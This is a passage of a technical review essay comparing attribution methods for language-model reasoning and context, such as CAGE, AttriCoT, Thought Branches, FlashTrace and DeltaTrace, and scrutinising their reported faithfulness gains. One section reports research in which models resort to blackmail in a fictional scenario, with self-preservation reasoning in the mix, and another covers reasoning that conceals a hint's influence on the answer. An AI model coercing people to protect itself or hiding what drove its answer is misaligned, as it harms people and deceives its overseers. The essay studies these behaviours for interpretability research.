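| Without sentence 1 | Without sentence 1 | 0.04 |

Fixed-response scoring of the answer resembles comparing the first two rows, which shows almost no effect. The total effect is the difference between the first and last rows, and nearly all of it passes through the wording of the reasoning. Statisticians call this kind of comparison causal mediation analysis.

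### Removing steps from a fixed trace

Researchers can also intervene on the reasoning itself. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter et al., 2026) distinguishes three levels at which one reasoning step can affect another. At the internal level, the representation of one step can affect the representation of a later one. A step can also change the distribution of reasoning the model might write next. At the local level, which the paper studies, a step affects the probability the model assigns to the later steps of one particular response.

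AttriCoT splits the prompt and response into units such as sentences. It removes one unit at a time, keeps the rest of the text, and records the average log-probability per token of every later unit. It then fits a linear model with a positive or negative coefficient for each pair of units. One run of the language model is enough to measure a removal's effect on all later units, so a text of 50 units needs only 50 runs in addition to the original. In the default version, if the fit has no penalty on large coefficients, each coefficient is a leave-one-out score. The coefficients resemble the table of raw scores that CAGE starts from, but AttriCoT does not clip, normalise or multiply them.

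Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models and five datasets of mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge questions. For each generated unit, they removed up to 20% of the earlier units, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured the area under the curve of falls in log-probability, where higher is better. The main competitor was the masking method from *Thought Anchors* (2025), which measures how much removing a sentence changes the model's whole distribution over next tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the results were:

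| Model | AttriCoT | *Thought Anchors*, better version | Best prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Llama-8B | 231.0 | 195.6 | 135.8 |
| DS-Qwen-14B | 216.7 | 181.8 | 153.5 |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | 138.6 | 123.4 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 166.6 | 161.3 | 72.1 |

AttriCoT leads the masking method by 3% to 19%, though the masking method was slightly ahead for Qwen3-8B on the logic puzzles. The circularity objection applies here too, since AttriCoT and the test both remove units and measure the log-probability of the original text. The much lower scores of the prompted models are more informative. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which is far larger than the four models being explained, could not reliably identify the important steps by reading the text.

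Adding an equal number of ablations that removed two units at once improved the GSM8K scores by less than 1%. This suggests single removals were enough to rank the steps well on this test, but it does not show that influence multiplies along a path as CAGE assumes.

The scores also show that the prompt's influence was high for the first generated units, generally fell as the reasoning developed, and rose again between about 50% and 80% of the way through the response. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model returns to the question to check its answer, but they have not yet confirmed this. If they are right, an attribution graph needs accurate direct edges from the prompt to late sentences as well as a chain through the early ones.

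AttriCoT holds the later text fixed, so it tests individual edges. It cannot show whether the model would have reached the same answer by another route if a step had been missing.

### Generating the reasoning anew

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, test how individual sentences in a model's reasoning affect the outcome. For each sentence, they keep the text before it and have the model generate a replacement and everything after it 100 times. They then compare the outcomes when the replacement has a different meaning with the outcomes when the original sentence is present.

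When a step is removed, the model may write the same idea again a few lines later, which makes the step look less important than it was. Macar and colleagues therefore keep resampling until the idea stays out of the response, and they call the number of interventions this takes the idea's resilience. They applied this method to four models that resort to blackmail in a fictional scenario. Statements about self-preservation usually disappeared after one to four interventions, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. Removing planning statements had a larger effect. An ordinary resampling test had shown roughly equal importance for every type of sentence, because it did not exclude responses in which the idea came back.

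*Thought Anchors* compares resampling with a forced-answer test, which makes the model answer immediately instead of continuing. In the resampling tests on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, sentences that made plans or expressed uncertainty mattered more than those that carried out calculations or recalled facts. A calculation can be essential to the next line yet have little effect when resampled, because the model would probably repeat it. An attribution graph could give that calculation a large weight without contradicting the resampling result, because the graph explains a single response, while resampling measures effects across many.

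The measured influence also depends on how a researcher changes the reasoning. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other responses had effects close to zero. Sentences that the model itself produced at the same point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. The handwritten sentences left the nearby reasoning unchanged in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for the model's own. The out-of-distribution objection therefore applies to reasoning steps too, but here the unnatural text makes an influence look too small.

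Another of their experiments isolates the influence that a hint has through the wording of the generated text. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 questions where the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each, they chose a response that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first sentence of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint, then the first two sentences, and so on. From each point, they had the model finish the response 100 times.

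As more of the reasoning was copied into a prompt without the hint, the model gave the hinted answer more often. The increase was usually gradual, so the influence was usually spread over many sentences rather than concentrated in one. Neither the hint's text nor any hidden states computed from it could affect the new answer, so the hint could influence that answer only through the words of the copied reasoning.

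The way the responses were selected weakens this conclusion somewhat, because a model can reach the same wrong answer without a hint, and copying that reasoning would also make the answer more common. Comparing random responses written with and without the hint would better estimate how much the hint contributed. Still, the experiment shows that a fixed-response test of the answer can miss the hint's influence on the reasoning. If a researcher deleted the hint but kept the complete reasoning, the answer might remain highly probable even when the hint had caused the model to reason that way.

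Generating anew is also expensive, because each altered prompt or step needs many full responses, whereas fixed-response scoring needs a single run.

### Attribution graphs in circuit tracing

The term "attribution graph" has a second meaning in interpretability research. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use it for a graph of the computation inside a network:

| | CAGE | Circuit tracing |
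|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Prompt and generated tokens or sentences | Internal features, token embeddings, error terms and possible output tokens |
| Edges | Clipped and normalised scores from a base method | Linear effects of one node on another |
| What the graph explains | Any part of a response | The prediction of one token |

A feature is a pattern of activity that the network uses in its computation, often with a recognisable meaning. Ameisen and colleagues find features by training a second network to imitate some of the model's layers. Error terms account for whatever the features fail to reproduce. In one example, the model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contains paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and from those features to the output.

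Circuit tracing and CAGE share some of their mathematics. Circuit-tracing graphs can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the less influential nodes. To measure influence, they take the absolute value of each weight, make each row sum to 1, and calculate (I − A)⁻¹ − I, which equals A(I − A)⁻¹. CAGE instead sets negative weights to zero, and it uses the calculated influence to produce the final explanation rather than to decide which nodes to keep.

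Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the sum predicts the effects of interventions. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph and measured the change in later features. The rank correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72. Influence along all paths also predicted the effect on the model's output better than direct edges did. This is encouraging evidence for adding up normalised paths, but it comes from features within a single prediction, in an 18-layer research model. The corresponding test for CAGE would compare its scores with how much the answer changes after the model writes new reasoning.

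Circuit tracing also comes closer to the internal standard of faithfulness, but it has gaps. It holds the model's attention patterns fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model attended to them. It also treats text the model has already generated as input. A graph for "19" in the marble problem could lead back to the "12" in the working, but explaining why the model wrote "12" would require a separate graph for that token.

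## The gains reported for attribution graphs over summed direct attribution

Walker and Ewetz write that CAGE improves the faithfulness of context attribution, with "average gains of up to 40%". The 40% figure comes from one dataset and is for attribution coverage, which measures agreement with sentences labelled as relevant. The deletion tests mask prompt sentences from highest-scored to lowest without using those labels, and the average gains on these tests were between 11% and 16%. All these percentages are relative increases in coverage or relative decreases in deletion scores.

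### The experiment

The main experiment used Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. For each model, Walker and Ewetz ran five base methods and turned each method's scores into two explanations, one by row attribution and one by an attribution graph. Each comparison uses the same base method for both explanations, so any difference comes from how the scores are combined.

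The five base methods are leave-one-out perturbation, context length probing, ReAGent, integrated gradients, and attention × IG, which multiplies attention weights by integrated-gradients scores. For ReAGent, Walker and Ewetz used Longformer, a model built for long texts, to fill the larger gaps.

The experiment used three datasets:

- **Facts** gives the model nine claims drawn from a collection of 87,026 verified Wikipedia claims and asks it to list three of them. The explanation covers two of the three listed claims.
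- **Math** consists of the arithmetic word problems with inserted distractors. The model writes out a solution, and the explanation covers its final sentence.
- **MoreHopQA** requires both finding information and reasoning about it. In one example, the model has to identify the director of a 2004 film and count the letters between the first and last letters of her first name. The answer is four, for the "arth" in Martha.

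In Facts, Walker and Ewetz sample three claims and use them as the response, so the model does not choose which claims to list. Fixed-response scoring still works on such a response, but the results are for text that the model might never have written.

This affects how to read one of their examples. The response lists claims 2, 3 and 5 from a prompt containing five claims, and the explanation covers the last two listed. Row attribution highlights claims 3 and 5. The graph also highlights claim 2, which Walker and Ewetz interpret as the model keeping track of what it has already listed to avoid repeating it. That is plausible, but the graph would look the same if claim 2 influenced the later ones in another way, such as by setting the format of the list.

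### Where the 40% comes from

Walker and Ewetz report attribution coverage only for Math, although they also know which claims each Facts response repeats. They used 500 examples for the three methods that replace text and 250 for the two based on integrated gradients. Each cell gives the average coverage with row attribution, then with the graph:

| Base method | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 3 8B |
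|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.551 → 0.635 | 0.160 → 0.151 | 0.382 → 0.414 | 0.582 → 0.580 |
| Attention × IG | 0.518 → 0.621 | 0.148 → 0.153 | 0.353 → 0.378 | 0.406 → 0.399 |
| Context length probing | 0.411 → 0.483 | 0.441 → 0.502 | 0.368 → 0.456 | 0.423 → 0.446 |
| ReAGent | 0.252 → 0.437 | 0.309 → 0.472 | 0.196 → 0.458 | 0.250 → 0.436 |
| Leave-one-out perturbation | 0.237 → 0.420 | 0.262 → 0.437 | 0.191 → 0.442 | 0.230 → 0.425 |

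The graph had higher coverage in 17 of the 20 comparisons, and in the other three its coverage was lower by less than 0.01. The largest gain was 134%, for ReAGent on Qwen 3 4B.

Averaging the 20 individual percentage gains reproduces the reported 40%, but the gains differ greatly between base methods. Perturbation and ReAGent gained about 87% on average, while the other three gained about 9%. Perturbation and ReAGent started from the lowest coverage, which makes their percentage gains larger. Averaging the coverage figures before comparing them gives a gain of 31%, from 0.33 without the graph to 0.44 with it.

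The five base methods have average coverages between 0.23 and 0.42 with row attribution, and between 0.39 and 0.47 with the graph. The graph's main effect on coverage is therefore to raise the two weakest methods to the level of the others.

Their start was probably weak because the answer remains almost certain while the working stays in place, so a method that tracks the answer's probability has little change to measure. Context length probing instead tracks the distribution over the whole vocabulary. The measured shift is never negative and can reflect small changes, which may be why its row attributions had much higher coverage.

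Walker and Ewetz give an example of this from a Math problem whose relevant sentences are the odd-numbered ones. Row attribution with perturbation misses sentences 1 and 3, while the graph highlights all the relevant sentences and no distractors. The graph is designed to do this, but we can't tell from average coverage how often it does, because coverage also rises when a method spreads its scores more evenly. Reporting the share of attribution that fell on distractors would have separated these two explanations for higher coverage.

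The graph also cannot compensate for a base method whose scores are poor throughout. On Llama 3 8B, integrated gradients had a coverage of 0.160 with row attribution and 0.151 with the graph.

### The deletion scores

The graph had the better score in all 120 comparisons on the deletion tests, 60 with RISE and 60 with MAS. Walker and Ewetz used 500 examples from each dataset and reported the results in three groups:

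| Datasets and models | Comparisons won | Average gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoreHopQA and Facts, 8B models | 40 of 40 | 11% | 30% |
| Math, all four models | 40 of 40 | 16% | 37% |
| MoreHopQA and Facts, 3B and 4B models | 40 of 40 | 11% | 28% |

The RISE scores for Qwen 3 8B show how uneven these gains were. Lower is better, and each cell again gives row attribution first:

| Base method | MoreHopQA | Facts | Math |
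|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.395 → 0.361 | 0.210 → 0.202 | 0.204 → 0.196 |
| Attention × IG | 0.383 → 0.369 | 0.235 → 0.232 | 0.223 → 0.218 |
| Context length probing | 0.249 → 0.236 | 0.185 → 0.184 | 0.161 → 0.158 |
| ReAGent | 0.307 → 0.233 | 0.209 → 0.160 | 0.202 → 0.149 |
| Leave-one-out perturbation | 0.305 → 0.230 | 0.207 → 0.159 | 0.195 → 0.154 |

Across all 120 comparisons, the average gain was about 21% for ReAGent and 20% for perturbation, compared with 8% for integrated gradients, 7% for attention × IG and 5% for context length probing. The two methods that gained most on coverage also gained most on deletion. This is evidence that the coverage gains do not come only from more even scores, since RISE depends only on the order in which sentences are removed.

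The 120 wins provide much less evidence than 120 independent results would. MAS adds a penalty to the RISE area, so a method that wins on RISE also wins on MAS unless its penalty exceeds the other method's by more than its lead on RISE. Subtracting the published RISE scores from the MAS scores gives an estimate of the penalty alone. By that estimate, the graph had a smaller penalty in 57 of the 60 pairs, an equal one in two and a larger one in one. The sizes of the graph's scores therefore also matched the measured effects better, so the MAS wins do not merely repeat the RISE wins.

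The base methods also overlap, since perturbation and context length probing make the same replacements and attention × IG includes integrated gradients. All five explain the same responses, so an unusual feature of a dataset would affect many comparisons at once.

### Choosing a base method or adding a graph

Changing the base method often affects faithfulness more than adding a graph does. On Qwen 3 8B, integrated gradients without a graph had the best coverage of all ten explanations, at 0.582. The graphs built from perturbation, ReAGent and context length probing all had coverages below 0.45.

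No base method was best on every test. Integrated gradients had the highest row-attribution coverage on three of the four models but nearly the lowest on Llama 3 8B. On MoreHopQA with Qwen 3 8B, integrated gradients had a RISE score of 0.395 with ordinary row attribution. Adding the graph improved this only to 0.361, while switching to context length probing and keeping ordinary row attribution improved it to 0.249.

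Context length probing had the best row-attribution RISE score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and was 0.001 from the best in the other. It also gained the least from the graph on the deletion tests. Part of the graph's average gain therefore comes from improving base methods that a well-informed user would not have chosen.

A stricter test compares the best graph with the best row attribution for each model and dataset. On RISE, the best graph was ahead in all 12 cases, by 1% to 18% and by 9% on average. On coverage, it was ahead by 14% to 20% for three of the four models and almost level for Qwen 3 8B. These gains are smaller than the published averages for coverage and deletion, but they are of more practical use because they measure whether the graph improves on the best alternative in the experiment.

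### Testing the normalisation

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE's two constraints on 100 MoreHopQA inputs by removing first the row normalisation and then the clipping of negative scores as well. They used two base methods and added a larger model, Qwen 3 14B. The RISE scores were:

| Model and base method | Row attribution | Full CAGE graph | Clipped, not normalised | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
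| Qwen 3 8B, perturbation | 0.241 | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.214 |
| Qwen 3 8B, attention × IG | 0.364 | 0.351 | 0.346 | 0.354 |
| Qwen 3 14B, perturbation | 0.179 | 0.139 | 0.183 | 0.180 |
| Qwen 3 14B, attention × IG | 0.335 | 0.332 | 0.332 | – |

(The row-attribution column uses clipped scores. Keeping the signs changes it only slightly, for example from 0.179 to 0.182 for perturbation on the 14B model.)

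Normalisation clearly improves the perturbation results. On the 8B model, the graph without it lowers the RISE score by 12%, and the full graph lowers it by 23%. On the 14B model, the unnormalised graph is slightly worse than row attribution, but the full graph is 22% better. All of the RISE gain on the 14B model therefore depends on normalisation. Tracing influence through generated text does not produce that gain unless the weights along the path are on a common scale.

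With attention × IG, by contrast, the clipped but unnormalised graph is slightly better than the full one on the 8B model, on both RISE (0.346 compared with 0.351) and MAS (0.441 compared with 0.444). On the 14B model, the two versions are identical to three decimals on both measures. Walker and Ewetz write that relaxing either constraint "consistently degrades performance", which their figures support for perturbation but not for attention × IG.

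With 100 inputs and a standard deviation of about 0.15, a difference of 0.005 is too small to show that the unnormalised version is better. It is safer to conclude that normalisation makes little difference for this base method. Perhaps the rows of attention × IG already have similar totals, so dividing by them would hardly change the relative weights.

Walker and Ewetz also conclude that CAGE still provides substantial gains on the larger model. This conclusion, too, holds only for perturbation, where MAS also improved by 29%. For attention × IG, the full graph improved both scores by about 1%.

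### How certain the differences are

The figure after each "±" sign in Walker and Ewetz's tables is the standard deviation across examples. It describes how much scores vary from one prompt to another, which is not the same as the uncertainty of the average. For perturbation on MoreHopQA with Qwen 3 8B, the RISE scores are 0.305 ± 0.14 with row attribution and 0.230 ± 0.09 with the graph. The two ranges overlap widely, but the averages come from 500 examples each. If the two sets of examples were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

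√(0.14²/500 + 0.09²/500) ≈ 0.007

The observed difference of 0.075 is about ten times as large, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

The same calculation for context length probing on Facts gives a standard error of 0.006 for a difference of 0.001. Twelve of the 120 wins were by 0.003 or less, and 11 of those were on Facts. On RISE, all 24 gains for perturbation and ReAGent are larger than three standard errors, but only about half of the other 36 gains are larger than two standard errors.

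This calculation probably overstates the uncertainty, because the row attribution and the graph explain the same responses. If one has a high RISE score on a prompt, the other probably does too. A paired test would check whether the average per-example difference between the two scores is distinguishable from zero. With 500 examples, an average difference of 0.001 would be more than two standard errors if the individual differences had a standard deviation of 0.01, but less than half a standard error if it were 0.05. Walker and Ewetz report neither a paired test nor the spread of the differences, so the smallest gains remain uncertain.

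Neither calculation would detect a bias in the test itself, and the choice of scored text could produce one.

### Which part of the response the tests scored

Walker and Ewetz say the deletion test measures the probability of the "original output". This could mean everything the model wrote or only the part being explained, which they call the "output" elsewhere. Later papers are more explicit. Pan and colleagues, who introduced FlashTrace, score the reasoning together with the answer, and Liang and colleagues score the full stored response, including the token that ends it.

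The choice matters most for Facts, where the explanation covers only two of the three listed claims. Suppose that masking each of the three corresponding prompt claims removes a third of the response's rescaled probability and that the other six claims have no effect. Row attribution ranks the two explained claims first and places the remaining one at random among the other seven. The graph ranks it third because it influenced the later text. The average RISE scores, ignoring the instruction sentence, would be:

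| Text scored | Row attribution | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| All three listed claims | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| The two explained claims | 0.11 | 0.11 |

(For the second row, masking each of the two explained claims removes half of the rescaled probability.)

If the test scored all three claims, the graph would have a large built-in advantage in this example, because it would give some weight to a claim that row attribution was not used to explain.

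The published scores do not establish whether the test scored only the explained sentence or the reasoning as well. The results for perturbation on Math suggest that it included the reasoning. If it scored only the explained sentence, no ranking could beat row attribution's at the first step, because row attribution already makes the same measurement. The graph's whole advantage would have to come from later steps, when several sentences are already masked, yet the graph improved the RISE score by 21% to 26% on the four models.

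However, context length probing had RISE gains of only 0.001 to 0.003 on Facts. Such small gains are hard to reconcile with a large built-in advantage, unless the method's row attributions already gave weight to the third claim.

If the tests did score whole responses, the graph should also have been compared with row attribution of the whole response. For Math and Facts, the published comparison applies row attribution only to the selected sentences, so in that case it would not show how much of the gain comes from following the graph's paths.

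### Methods missing from the comparison

None of the five base methods fits a surrogate model, which predicts the response's probability based on which sources are present. The main omission is ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues. Walker and Ewetz cite ContextCite and AT2 but test neither. Their perturbation method follows the leave-one-out approach of Liu and colleagues.

The omission matters because deletion tests remove sources cumulatively. ContextCite fits its weights to prompts with many sources missing at once, so it might rank sentences better than leave-one-out does in the later steps. It would also be a strong competitor without a graph if applied to the whole response. The experiment shows that a graph improves on row attribution for five base methods, but it doesn't show that a graph improves on the best context attributions available when CAGE appeared in December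 2025.

ContextCite could also supply the scores for a graph. Tang and colleagues tried something similar in Tokengeist, using ContextCite as one of five methods for tracing a statement back through a conversation. For all four models they tested, recursive tracing with ContextCite recovered the labelled sources in a conversation better than a single application did. This result supports tracing through generated text, but it does not show that a ContextCite graph would have better RISE or MAS scores.

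The papers that build most directly on the CAGE results also do not replicate them. Pan and colleagues adapted Walker and Ewetz's code for several baselines but did not run CAGE itself, which they describe as limited to sentences and too computationally demanding for long contexts. Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with FlashTrace and five older methods, but not with CAGE.

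## Later tracing methods and how they score

Four attribution methods from 2026 are relevant to whether following influence through generated text improves faithfulness. FlashTrace makes tracing fast enough for long reasoning. DeltaTrace explains the whole response at once, without tracing from one generated token to another. Tokengeist traces statements back through conversations, and VTRACE adds up paths in models that read images as well as text. None has a published comparison with CAGE, so their results are evidence about tracing in general rather than about CAGE's graph.

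### FlashTrace

Building an attribution graph takes one run of the base method for every generated token or sentence, which can take hours for long reasoning. Pan and colleagues presented FlashTrace at ICML 2026 as a faster alternative that explains a whole span of text in a single calculation.

Pan and colleagues started from the pilot measurement in which generated text received more than 90% of the attribution. The pilot used a single variable-tracking example, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. They name AttnLRP as the pilot's attribution method in the main text, but say in an appendix that the recovery figures came from perturbation.

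FlashTrace builds on information flow routes, which measures how much each source adds to a token's internal vector. If y is that vector and z is the part of it that came from one source, the score is

proximity(z, y) = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's components. For y = (3, 1) and z = (2, 0), the score is 4 − 2 = 2. Information flow routes repeats this for every token to be explained. FlashTrace first adds up the vectors of all the tokens in the span, adds up each source's contributions to them, and compares the two totals once.

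FlashTrace saves time by computing a source's contribution to a whole span at once. In attention, a source's contribution to a later token is an attention weight multiplied by a vector that depends only on the source. FlashTrace can therefore add up the weights, which are single numbers, and multiply the vector by the total once. It explained 5,000 generated tokens in less than 20 seconds, while information flow routes took more than 38 minutes. Its advantage over information flow routes is much smaller when the explained text is short. On HotpotQA prompts of 2,048 tokens, FlashTrace took 3.6 seconds, information flow routes took 5.1 and AttnLRP took 1.2.

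Adding vectors before comparing them can hide a source's influence. If a source contributes (2, 0) to one token and (−2, 0) to another, the total is zero and so is its score. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but say they did not see it harm their results. They also say that evidence spread thinly over many tokens may not rank near the top, and that formatting and connective words can get more attribution than their meaning justifies.

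The recursive step follows the attribution that lands on the reasoning. FlashTrace first explains the answer, which gives every prompt and reasoning token a share of the attribution. It then explains the reasoning as one span, in which each token counts in proportion to the share it has just received. It can repeat this for further hops. The final score of the prompt tokens is

final = w₀ + ρ₀·w₁ + ρ₀·ρ₁·w₂ + …

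where w₀ contains the prompt's shares when the answer is explained, w₁ contains them after one hop, and each ρ is the share that went to reasoning at that stage.

Suppose 0.1 of the answer's attribution goes to prompt sentence p1, 0.1 to p2 and 0.8 to the reasoning. The reasoning's own attribution is split into 0.3 for p1, 0.1 for p2 and 0.6 for other reasoning. After one hop, p1 scores 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34 and p2 scores 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. The remaining 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 is still on the reasoning. CAGE would continue until all of it reached the prompt, whereas FlashTrace stops after one hop in its main experiments.

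### What the recursive step contributes

Pan and colleagues tested FlashTrace on MoreHopQA with different numbers of hops, using 100 responses from Qwen 3 8B. They also built an exhaustive baseline that applies information flow routes to every reasoning token separately and traces the influence back without merging tokens into a span. They describe it as similar in concept to CAGE, though it works on tokens instead of sentences. Lower is better for both scores:

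| Method | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow routes, no recursion | 0.146 | 0.228 |
| FlashTrace, no recursion | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| FlashTrace, one hop | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| FlashTrace, two hops | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| FlashTrace, three hops | 0.133 | 0.209 |
| Exhaustive token-level trace | 0.116 | 0.193 |

One recursive hop lowers MAS by only 0.004 and raises RISE by 0.001, although Pan and colleagues write that it "significantly improves faithfulness". FlashTrace keeps almost all of its advantage over information flow routes without recursion, so that advantage must come from treating the answer as a single span.

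The exhaustive trace is better evidence for tracing because it uses the same base method as information flow routes and lowers the RISE score by about 20%. It took 11.2 seconds per example, compared with 0.72 for FlashTrace. Its lead of 0.012 over FlashTrace is less certain because Pan and colleagues report no standard deviations. If the scores vary across prompts about as much as in Walker and Ewetz's tests on the same dataset, where the standard deviation was near 0.1, the standard error of the difference between two independent samples of 100 would be about 0.014, which is larger than the lead. A paired comparison on the same prompts could be more precise.

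FlashTrace had a better RISE score than information flow routes on ten of the eleven retrieval, tracking and HotpotQA tasks built from the RULER benchmark, though in one case by less than 0.001. Information flow routes had the better MAS score on six of the eleven. With two needles to find, for example, FlashTrace scored 0.068 on RISE and 0.163 on MAS, while information flow routes scored 0.075 and 0.140. FlashTrace therefore tends to rank the tokens better, but on the six tasks where its MAS score was worse, the sizes of its scores match the measured effects less well.

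FlashTrace and information flow routes had close RISE scores on competition mathematics problems (MATH), at 0.348 and 0.354. Their MAS scores differed more, at 0.446 and 0.490. With Llama 3.1 8B, FlashTrace led on both measures, for MATH and for the average over the RULER tasks.

### The code test

The largest gap between FlashTrace and a baseline comes from a test on 133 Python programming exercises. Qwen 3 8B edited a code file, and the attribution methods explained the edit in terms of the user's request and the existing code:

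| Method | Text explained | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow routes | Last line | 0.710 | 0.782 |
| Information flow routes | Average over tokens | 0.707 | 0.773 |
| FlashTrace | All the generated code | 0.013 | 0.173 |

Pan and colleagues say both baselines explain only the final line of the generated code. If the test scored all the code, as their general description of the metric implies, the comparison was unfair. The last line of a function may be a short return statement that depends on little of the request, so an attribution could explain that line perfectly and still rank the sources of the other lines near the bottom.

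A fair test would give both methods the same target. Information flow routes could explain every generated token and average the results, or the test could score only the last line. The label "average over tokens" might mean that one baseline covered all the code, but that would conflict with the description in the text. It would also be surprising for the same underlying method to score 0.707 on a target where FlashTrace scored 0.013, when the two were close on the other tasks.

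The area can't be lower than 0.025 with 20 equal steps and the usual trapezoid rule, so the code test that gave 0.013 must have used a different number of steps or a different formula for the area.

In a separate experiment on HotpotQA, FlashTrace's RISE score worsened from 0.033 to 0.214 and its recovery rate fell from 38.4% to 16.1% when the method explained only the last token of the response. The method was the same in both cases, so a difference in targets could account for much of the gap in the code test.

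### DeltaTrace

DeltaTrace, from October 2026, targets the whole response. Liang and colleagues designed it to divide the effect of masking all the sources into signed scores. It compares a run on the original prompt with a run on the masked prompt and works backwards through the network.

Ordinary gradients cannot divide the difference exactly, because they describe the effect of a tiny change and masking is a large one. DeltaTrace uses secant slopes instead. For an operation with one input, the slope is the change in output between the two runs divided by the change in input:

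slope = (output₁ − output₀) / (input₁ − input₀)

Many operations in a transformer multiply two quantities that both change. Suppose masking lowers an attention weight from 0.6 to 0.2 and the value it multiplies from 10 to 5. The output falls from 6 to 1, a change of 5. DeltaTrace multiplies each input's change by the other input's average over the two runs:

- The weight gets 0.4 × 7.5 = 3.
- The value gets 5 × 0.4 = 2.

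These add up to 5, whereas gradients at the original prompt would give 4 and 3, which add up to 7. Every operation preserves the total, so the token scores add up to the measured change in log-probability. This still holds when the scores are summed over sentences or passages.

The total is exact, but its division among tokens depends on how the joint effect of two inputs is split. An equal split is reasonable, but other splits would give the same total. A token's score is also not the effect of removing that token alone. When two passages repeat the same fact, leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, whereas DeltaTrace's scores for the two must add up to the full effect of masking both. This avoids missing repeated evidence, but a high score doesn't mean that deleting the passage alone would change the response.

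Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on the 1,243 examples that Pan and colleagues had released. It had the lowest RISE score of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks and the lowest MAS score on 11. These are six of the tasks:

| Task | RISE, information flow routes | RISE, FlashTrace | RISE, DeltaTrace | MAS, information flow routes | MAS, FlashTrace | MAS, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
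| MoreHopQA | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.070 | 0.228 | 0.205 | 0.155 |
| MATH | 0.354 | 0.349 | 0.232 | 0.490 | 0.446 | 0.332 |
| HotpotQA | 0.075 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.166 | 0.128 | 0.100 |
| Eight values for one key | 0.205 | 0.183 | 0.116 | 0.275 | 0.248 | 0.172 |
| Eight different keys | 0.371 | 0.352 | 0.429 | 0.460 | 0.427 | 0.605 |
| Variable tracking, ten assignments | 0.153 | 0.143 | 0.140 | 0.201 | 0.198 | 0.184 |

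FlashTrace had the lowest RISE score on the three tasks that require several different keys. DeltaTrace's RISE and MAS results come from slightly different rankings, because it keeps negative scores for RISE and sets them to zero for MAS.

Liang and colleagues then compared DeltaTrace with FlashTrace on Qwen 3.5 9B, which has a running memory in place of some attention layers. DeltaTrace had the lower RISE score on 9 of the 13 tasks and the lower MAS score on 12. DeltaTrace needs two forward passes and one backward pass, and on 16 examples with Qwen 3 8B it took about as long as FlashTrace with one hop.

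### Whether a whole-response target needs tracing

On MoreHopQA, DeltaTrace, which does no explicit tracing, did better than the exhaustive trace, which follows every reasoning token. DeltaTrace's RISE score was 0.070, compared with 0.116 for the exhaustive trace (lower is better), on nearly the same set of examples.

This makes sense because the deletion test scores the reasoning as well as the answer. A method that explains the whole response already captures the prompt's direct influence on each reasoning sentence, so tracing is needed only to explain the answer alone.

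DeltaTrace also matches the deletion test unusually closely. Both use end-of-sequence tokens, score the full stored response, and compare the original prompt with one in which every eligible source is masked. DeltaTrace divides among the tokens the same difference that the test rescales to run from 1 to 0. FlashTrace and the other baselines start from the answer, so some of DeltaTrace's lead may come from attributing the same text that the test scores. The published comparison doesn't include FlashTrace with the whole response as its initial span, or leave-one-out attribution of the whole response, which would be the simplest check.

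However, the tasks with several keys show that the close match doesn't guarantee a good result. And on variable tracking, DeltaTrace recovered 87.8% of the labelled evidence when it explained only the answer, compared with 76.6% for FlashTrace with three hops. Although DeltaTrace does not follow the wording of the reasoning in this case, its backward pass goes through the hidden states of the reasoning tokens, which can carry information from the prompt. Its advantage is therefore probably not due to the target alone.

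### A ranking that depends on the definition of recall

The same variable-tracking results reverse one of FlashTrace's strongest findings. Liang and colleagues ranked only passage tokens and allowed larger budgets for the two longest chains, and their recovery rates, in percent, differ greatly from those of Pan and colleagues:

| Task | Information flow routes, Pan and colleagues | FlashTrace, Pan and colleagues | Information flow routes, Liang and colleagues | FlashTrace, Liang and colleagues |
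|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three parallel chains | 13.6 | 69.8 | 81.2 | 72.4 |
| Four assignments | 25.3 | 75.5 | 70.1 | 68.3 |
| Six assignments | 20.2 | 65.9 | 83.7 | 82.2 |
| Ten assignments | 15.5 | 51.4 | 82.7 | 83.4 |
| Average | 18.7 | 65.7 | 79.4 | 76.6 |

FlashTrace leads by 47 points under one definition and trails by about 3 under the other. The larger budgets can't explain the reversal on the first two tasks, where both papers used 10%. Liang and colleagues also gave FlashTrace three hops, while Pan and colleagues gave it one, but this difference can't explain why the scores for information flow routes rose by 45 to 68 points.

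The most likely explanation is that information flow routes found the right assignments in the passage but ranked the question and instructions above them. AttnLRP's average follows the same pattern, rising from about 20% to 79%. If this explanation is right, FlashTrace originally led because it gives less weight to the question, not because it is better at distinguishing evidence from filler.

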